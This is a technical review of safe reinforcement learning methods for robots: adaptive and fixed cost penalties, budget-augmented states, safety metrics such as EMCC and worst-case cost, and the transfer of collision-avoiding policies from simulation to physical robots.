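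PID control did better on HASARD, the set of Doom tasks in which a fixed penalty left costs over budget on some levels and under budget on others. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists archived results for six tasks at three levels. PPO with a PID multiplier earned a higher return than PPO with the ordinary update in all 18 cases. With the PID multiplier, average cost exceeded the budget in half of the cases, but never by more than 5 per cent.

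Even where an adaptive penalty only matches the best fixed one, it takes far less computing to find. Each fixed coefficient came from a sweep of 25 settings with ten runs each, or 250 runs in total. An adaptive agent takes one run if the step size is suitable, and a designer can try many step sizes before using as much computing as a sweep.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

A multiplier applies the same penalty to every unsafe step in a batch, however much of the limit the agent has already used in that episode. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds the part of the limit that remains, called the budget, to the agent's state. With a limit of 25, the budget starts at 25 and falls by 1 with each unsafe step. The agent receives the ordinary task reward until the budget runs out, and a large negative reward instead after that.

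Suppose the robot reaches a barrier that takes 8 unsafe steps to cross. Crossing may be worthwhile if it has 20 unsafe steps left in its budget, but it should turn back if it has only 5. An ordinary policy has to behave the same way in both cases, because its observations don't include the number of unsafe steps already taken.

The method also aims to keep every episode within the budget, which is a stricter kind of safety than a limit on the average.

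There is no multiplier to oscillate, but the designer has to choose the negative reward for an empty budget, which raises the same difficulties as choosing any other penalty. If that reward is the same at every later step, the agent has no reason to avoid further hazards once the budget is gone. The agent also has more to learn, because the right action in a given place now depends on the remaining budget.

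Yu and colleagues report mixed results for a version based on PPO. In five tasks where simulated robots had to run or swim under a speed limit, its average costs were between 3 and 19, within the cost limit of 25. On HASARD, it exceeded the cost limit in 11 of 18 cases. In a cliff-descent task with a limit of 50, its cost was 424, not much below the 476 of an agent that ignored cost. When it met the limit on the harder levels, it often collected very little reward. These are averages over episodes, so they do not show how often individual episodes stayed within the limit.

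### A multiplier without a running total

Yu and colleagues propose a different change, called Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA), which calculates λ from the latest batch of episodes instead of adding to its previous value. If the policy stays fixed, the ordinary Lagrangian problem for λ has an extreme solution: λ should be 0 when the cost is below the limit and as large as possible when it is above. Small steps avoid this jump but create the lag. SDLA changes the problem so that its exact solution varies smoothly. It chooses the λ between 0 and 10 that minimises

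τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

Here R and C are an episode's total reward and cost, E stands for the average over episodes, c is the average cost, and τ and β are constants. Unless λ is at one end of its range, the solution satisfies

λ = β(c + m − d)

where m is a second average of the cost. It gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised total, R − λC. With τ = 1, which Yu and colleagues used, an episode that scores 5 below another gets less than 1 per cent of its weight, so m may depend mostly on one episode in the batch.

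If every episode has the same cost, m equals c and the formula becomes λ = β(2c − d). With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the penalty begins at a cost of 12.5, half the limit. It rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit.

Without the running total, the cost need not settle at the limit. In this simplified case, an agent that needs λ = 1 settles at a cost of 17.5 and gives up some return unnecessarily, while one that needs λ = 4 settles at 32.5, above the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best permitted policy under certain conditions. One condition is that β matches the task's correct multiplier, which is another quantity that a designer does not know in advance. However, in the one task where they report testing a range of values for β, the final cost stayed below 25 for all of them, and the return changed little.

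On HASARD, SDLA was the only method whose average cost stayed within the budget in all 18 cases, and in each case it had the highest return of the methods that met the budget. A PID agent with a cost of 50.5 against a budget of 50 counts as a failure in this comparison. Such a strict cutoff favors SDLA, which often finished far below the budget.

On the easiest level of one task, where SDLA's gain was largest, it earned 19.5 at a cost of 12.8, while PID control earned 9.0 at 49.8. But PPO trained without regard to cost earned only 9.7. Yu and colleagues made five new runs of their own method and took the others from an archive with three runs per method. A fully trained agent that ignores cost should earn at least as much as one that limits it, so the archived runs had not found the best behaviour. The difference in return may have as much to do with exploration or training settings as with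 the penalty.

When the ordinary update was rerun on two of the speed-limited tasks, 38.7 per cent of training batches with the Ant robot exceeded the limit, compared with 6.7 per cent under SDLA, and the final return was almost the same. With Walker2d, the shares were 41.7 per cent under the ordinary update and 13.0 per cent under SDLA. SDLA moved the multiplier λ about ten times as far at each update, so the cost can stay steady while the multiplier varies. The main experiments do not include Safety Gym's navigation tasks, where random layouts make the measured cost noisier.

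### The case for stating a limit

All these methods take the cost limit as given. Ray and colleagues argue that limits are a natural way to express safety requirements. Engineers make a system safe by keeping it away from the conditions that lead to harm, and their standards describe those conditions directly. Unlike a penalty coefficient, a limit of 25 unsafe steps also keeps its meaning when the designer changes the robot, the reward or the learning algorithm. Gradient balancing removes only the effect of the units on the coefficient's meaning.

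Someone still has to choose the limit, though. Ray and colleagues used 25 in all 18 environments, whatever the robot or the number of hazards. Someone who picks a limit without seeing the frontier does not know how much return the agent will lose. In Goal, a limit of 10 led to a steep drop in return, which no one could have predicted from the number alone.

Ray and colleagues also argue that, beyond some point, reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. A constrained agent can stop there, while a penalty keeps rewarding further reductions. With λ = 1, an agent would give up almost 20 units of return to go from 20 unsafe steps to none, even if the designer was content with 25.

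A cost limit suits some costs better than others. A motor that runs below its rated temperature gains little from running cooler still, but a robot that bumps into people 5 times per episode is safer than one that does so 20 times, whatever the limit. Ray and colleagues seem to accept that costs below the limit can still matter. They rank agents that meet the limit by their cost rate, because a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and they count all costs during training, not just those above the limit.

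### Who specifies the cost?

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning also object that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another, an objection Ray and colleagues set out themselves. An agent can exploit a badly designed reward by scoring well without doing what the designer wanted, and the cost function that a constrained agent also needs can be wrong too. If it counts contact with vases but not with people, the agent can stay within its limit and still hurt someone.

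Ray and colleagues reply that designers need not write the cost function by hand, because methods that learn a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do may make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer to other tasks. For example, a reward learned for assembling one product may not help much with assembling another, but a cost learned for hitting a person applies to both jobs.

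They did not test this, but they suggest training an agent on one Safety Gym task and then moving it to another with the same hazards, to see whether it stays safe while it learns the new task.

The transfer argument supports keeping cost separate from reward, but that does not require a limit. A designer could put the same learned cost function into a fixed penalty, r − λc, in the new task. A limit spares the designer from having to find a new λ. The reply also does not address the critics' main point, because an agent can exploit errors in a cost function whether it is learned or handwritten.

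### The case for a single reward

The theoretical case for a fixed penalty is strong when there is one cost and one limit. Because the duality gap is zero, training with the right coefficient leads to a policy that meets the limit wherever the frontier curves. The agent's goal then stays the same throughout training, so there is no feedback loop to oscillate and no step size or gain to tune for λ.

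A fixed penalty is also more direct when the designer knows what an accident costs. If the accident is a broken vase, the coefficient is the cost of replacing the vase divided by the earnings from each delivery, and the best number of broken vases follows from it. To set a limit, the designer would need to know that number in advance. A fixed penalty also gives a usable compromise when no policy can meet a proposed limit, whereas an adaptive penalty would keep rising throughout training.

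But some requirements do not translate into any fixed weighting. In a monitoring example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent must divide its time between two regions and the place between them, and no fixed weights pick out a policy that does this. They include the multipliers in the agent's state and keep updating them after training, so that the agent moves on when it has neglected another region for too long.

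A milder form of this problem can occur when a robot faces only one kind of hazard. Where the frontier between task reward and safety cost is straight, an agent trained with the right penalty coefficient may learn either a reckless policy or a cautious one. An adaptive penalty can move back and forth across that coefficient so that the average cost over training meets the limit. However, the designer usually keeps only the final policy, whose cost may be above or below the limit.

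## What do the benchmark scores leave out?

Fixed and adaptive penalties both depend on the number of unsafe steps in an episode. In Safety Gym, 25 one-step contacts with hazards and a single 25-step contact both have a cost of 25, so they receive the same penalty and just meet the usual limit. But one may be more harmful than the other. The long contact is worse if the hazard is a hot surface, while the short ones may be worse if the robot bumps into a different person each time.

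### Long and short contacts

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). The calculation has three steps:

1. For each training episode, divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode.
2. Keep the highest value in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
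3. Average these values over the batches.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, 25 separate one-step contacts give 1/1,000, or 0.001, while a single contact of 25 steps gives 0.025. The second step of the calculation keeps only the highest value, so a batch of ten episodes scores 0.025 if one contains the long contact, even if the other nine have no contacts.

Eckel and colleagues regard long violations as more harmful than occasional short ones. They also argue that the agent learns more from short visits to the unsafe area, because they show where that area begins.

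The researchers trained five constrained algorithms three times each and averaged the worst tenth of batches in each third of training. In two comparisons, the algorithms ranked differently on expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) than on the cost rate, which is the share of all training steps that were unsafe. One comparison used PointCircle1, the Safety-Gymnasium circling task. The other used the hardest level of Circle2D, a small task in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle.

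| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PointCircle1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

WCSAC is a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes instead of the average of all of them.

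On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian had half the cost rate of SAC-Lagrangian but a higher EMCC throughout. Part of the difference in EMCC may come from batch size. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the highest of 20 values is usually higher than a single value. Suppose two agents behave identically, and in one episode out of 20 they have a contact that lasts 60 per cent of the episode, with no contact in the rest. About 64 per cent of the 20-episode batches would include such a contact, so the worst tenth of those batches would average 0.6. Only 5 per cent of the single-episode batches would include one, so their worst tenth would average 0.3.

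The comparison on Circle2D is more convincing. CPO used batches of ten episodes, compared with one for WCSAC, and still had a lower EMCC at the same cost rate.

An unsafe agent can have a low EMCC. On level 2 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.18, which is a run of 9 steps in a 50-step episode. The final policy's average cost was also 9, above the limit of 5, because the agent had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area by a short route. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost.

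### Averages that hide bad episodes

A limit on expected cost still allows some episodes to go far over the limit. Eckel and colleagues also measured the average cost of the worst half of episodes after training, a form of conditional value at risk. The average for the other half can be calculated from this figure and the overall average.

| Task | Algorithm | Cost limit | All episodes | Worst half | Other half |
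|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 2 | CPO | 5 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| PointCircle1 | CPO | 25 | 13.2 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| Hopper speed task | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25 | 42.6 | 85.2 | 0 |

In the first row, the average cost meets the limit, but the cost in the worst half of episodes does not. The next two rows have similar average costs, but the Hopper agent's cost was almost the same in every episode, while most of the CPO agent's cost came from half of its episodes. On PointGoal1, half of CPO's test episodes had no unsafe steps, and the others averaged 85 unsafe steps.

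*SHAPO* is designed to make such bad episodes rarer by changing how the agent learns from rare actions. Before each update, the algorithm finds the small change to the policy that would most lower the penalised total. It then computes how to improve this worse policy and applies that improvement to the original one. This gives rare actions more influence on the update when they turn out badly and less when they turn out well.

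The paper gives formulas for a simplified case with one state. With its example setting for the size of the change, an action three standard deviations from the policy's average has about 30 per cent more influence if it turns out badly and 24 per cent less if it turns out well. For an action one standard deviation away, the difference is about 1 per cent.

*SHAPO* reports cost distributions for two running robots, where a fall counts as a cost. The new update lowered the 95th percentile of cost per episode for the Ant robot. For Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so *SHAPO* reports a reduction at the 80th percentile instead. This suggests that at least one Walker2d episode in 20 still ended in a fall. The evidence on bad episodes comes from these running tasks, and the method may not have the same effect in navigation, where a robot can collect many units of cost in one episode.

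Averages over training runs can hide failures in a similar way. In Spoor and colleagues' Circle experiment with a cost limit of 25, the agents with a PID-controlled penalty had an average cost of 23.4, with a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If the costs were normally distributed, about four runs in ten would have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that any single run is more likely to meet the real one.

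### Cost during training and cost afterwards

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the cost rate over the whole of training because a lower rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. They expect more agents to learn in the real world, particularly for tasks that involve people, who are hard to simulate. Accidents during training would then do real harm. If all the training is in a simulator, these accidents are usually not a concern, and the designer can concentrate on the final policy.

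They prefer a rate to a total because rates can be compared between runs of different lengths. A rate is also easy to compare with the cost limit, since 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is a rate of 0.025.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses of the cost rate. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start. If an agent takes 100 unsafe steps per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode after that, its cost rate is 0.055 after 2 million steps and 0.019 after 10 million. The rate falls even though the total number of unsafe steps rises from 110,000 to 190,000.

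The cost rate and the final cost can also rank algorithms differently. On PointGoal1, Eckel and colleagues found a cost rate of 0.01 for CPO and 0.05 for TRPO-Lagrangian, or about 10 and 50 unsafe steps per episode. In tests after training, CPO had the higher average cost, at 42.6 compared with 27.1 for TRPO-Lagrangian. With only three runs per algorithm and ten test episodes per run, the reversal may be due to chance.

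Studies also define final cost differently. Spoor and colleagues averaged the cost over the last 5 per cent of training, when the agent was still exploring with random actions. The cost may be different when the agent acts without this random exploration.

### Frontiers depend on the algorithm

A measured frontier depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training as well as the task. *SHAPO* combined its new update with four existing algorithms, using a cost limit of 10 and five runs of 10 million steps on each navigation task. The update improved the return, the cost rate or both in every case. With a PID-controlled penalty, it also gave better combinations of return and cost rate for every starting value of λ tested.

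The robots and hazards had not changed, so the original algorithms had not reached the best possible trade-off between performance and safety. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because the experiment searched for good values of the two settings that the new update added but kept the existing algorithms' settings fixed. With the update, training on PointGoal1 also took 100 minutes instead of 85 for the same number of steps.

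The choice between PPO and SAC also changed the shape of the frontier in Spoor and colleagues' preliminary test on the Circle task.

A poorly trained agent can make safety look much more expensive than it is. These results for PointGoal1 come from two studies:

| Study | Method | Training steps | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckel and colleagues | SAC-Lagrangian | 10 million | 25.7 | 57.1 |
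| Eckel and colleagues | TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | −1.6 | 27.1 |
| Spoor and colleagues | PPO, fixed penalty | 35 million | 23.8 | 25.5 |

Most of the apparent conflict between return and safety came from TRPO-Lagrangian's failure to learn the task. In the first two rows alone, avoiding 30 unsafe steps appears to require giving up all of the return, at 0.91 units per step. The PPO agents took even fewer unsafe steps and kept almost all of the return. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, they gave up only 0.06 units for each unsafe step avoided.

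The two studies used different network sizes and measured cost at different times, so their figures are only roughly comparable. But these differences are unlikely to account for a 25-unit gap in return. Longer training or a larger network may be one reason the PPO agents did better.

Each measured point shows a combination of return and cost that an agent can achieve, but better combinations may be possible. With a better algorithm, the steep drop that Spoor and colleagues found between cost limits of 25 and 10 on PointGoal1 might be more gradual.

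### Simplified hazards and familiar layouts

Ray and colleagues say their environments were inspired by real safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. In the simulation, a hazard is a flat circle that does nothing to the robot. A real obstacle often stops or slows the robot, which gives the agent a reason to avoid it even without a penalty. A penalty coefficient tuned on flat circles may therefore be larger than necessary for solid obstacles.

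Sensing is also easier than in the real world. By default, the simulated distance scanners calculate their readings from a list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene. Each scanner detects only one kind of object, so the robot does not have to work out whether something ahead is a hazard or a goal. A physical robot might need a camera to find a patch of wet floor, because an ordinary laser scanner mounted above the floor would miss it.

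The random layouts prevent agents from memorising a route, but training and test layouts come from the same distribution. Ray and colleagues did not set aside a group of layouts for testing, although their software allows it. A low cost in the benchmark therefore gives little information about how safely an agent would handle larger hazards or narrower gaps.

With only the original contact penalty, Hao's simulated arm usually failed when the pillars were thicker than in training. Hao points out that a limit on collisions would not necessarily prevent this, since a policy can meet the limit at the training size without leaving any extra room. Varying pillar size during training is another possible remedy, but Hao did not test it.

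*Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) argues that navigation policies transfer better to real robots when trained in lower-fidelity simulation, and discusses how policies can overfit to simulated dynamics. The Point robot's simple movement is therefore not enough reason to expect poor real-world results. Sensing errors and unfamiliar layouts may be more serious problems.

### From simulation to a physical robot

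Raising the penalty may improve safety less on a physical robot than in simulation. In the earlier clearance model, an agent trained with λ = 1 kept 29 cm from a hazard and touched it in 0.31 per cent of passes. If the physical robot's movements are twice as uncertain, the same clearance leads to contact in 5.6 per cent of passes. Training with a λ ten times larger would make contact ten times rarer in simulation but only about three times rarer on the physical robot.

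Few studies seem to have varied a collision penalty in simulation and then tested the resulting policies on hardware. Dag, Angleraud and colleagues (2021), in *Monolithic vs. hybrid controller for multi-objective Sim-to-Real learning*, did part of this with a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In simulation, they varied the penalty, the success bonus and the distance from the obstacle at which the penalty began. The highest success rate and the lowest collision rate came from opposite extremes of the penalty and bonus settings.

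They then chose one setting and tested it on a physical arm. They also tested a hybrid controller, which uses a policy trained to reach the target until the obstacle gets close, then switches to one trained to avoid the obstacle. The results in the table are averages over five obstacle paths, with ten attempts at each.

| Controller | Success, simulated | Success, physical | Collisions, simulated | Collisions, physical |
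|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 28% | 24% | 52% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 66% | 58% | 28% | 36% |

The physical results were slightly worse for both controllers, but with 50 attempts each, the differences could be due to chance. On one obstacle path, the single policy did not move at all, either in simulation or on the real arm. Only one penalty setting was tested on the hardware, so the experiment cannot show whether a penalty that is safer in simulation is also safer on a physical robot.

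Pham and colleagues also varied their penalty only in simulation. They thought a well-designed reward could eventually reduce collisions, but that learning on real robots required a method that never violates safety constraints.

For mobile robots, the closest comparison is the two-stage training by Wang, Lian and Zhang. It changed both the size and the timing of the penalty, so it cannot show how size alone affected their physical robot.

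Other studies that transfer navigation policies to real robots each describe a single collision penalty, but its size varies greatly. *Rethinking Sim2Real* subtracts 0.03 for a collision and 0.002 for each step, so a collision is penalized as much as 15 extra steps. *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal* (2023) uses the same step penalty but subtracts only 0.003 for a collision, the equivalent of one and a half steps. Collisions often happened when the robot moved backwards, so that study discouraged them mainly with a 0.3 penalty for backward movement, which a designer looking only at the collision penalty would miss.

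At the other extreme, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the collision penalty and the reward for reaching the goal to the same value, 30. It also adds a penalty that grows exponentially as the robot approaches an obstacle.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) also penalises the robot before contact. Its simulator subtracts 1 from the reward for a collision and 0.01 in some areas, which are meant to keep the robot away from certain objects, such as the boundaries of the real environment.
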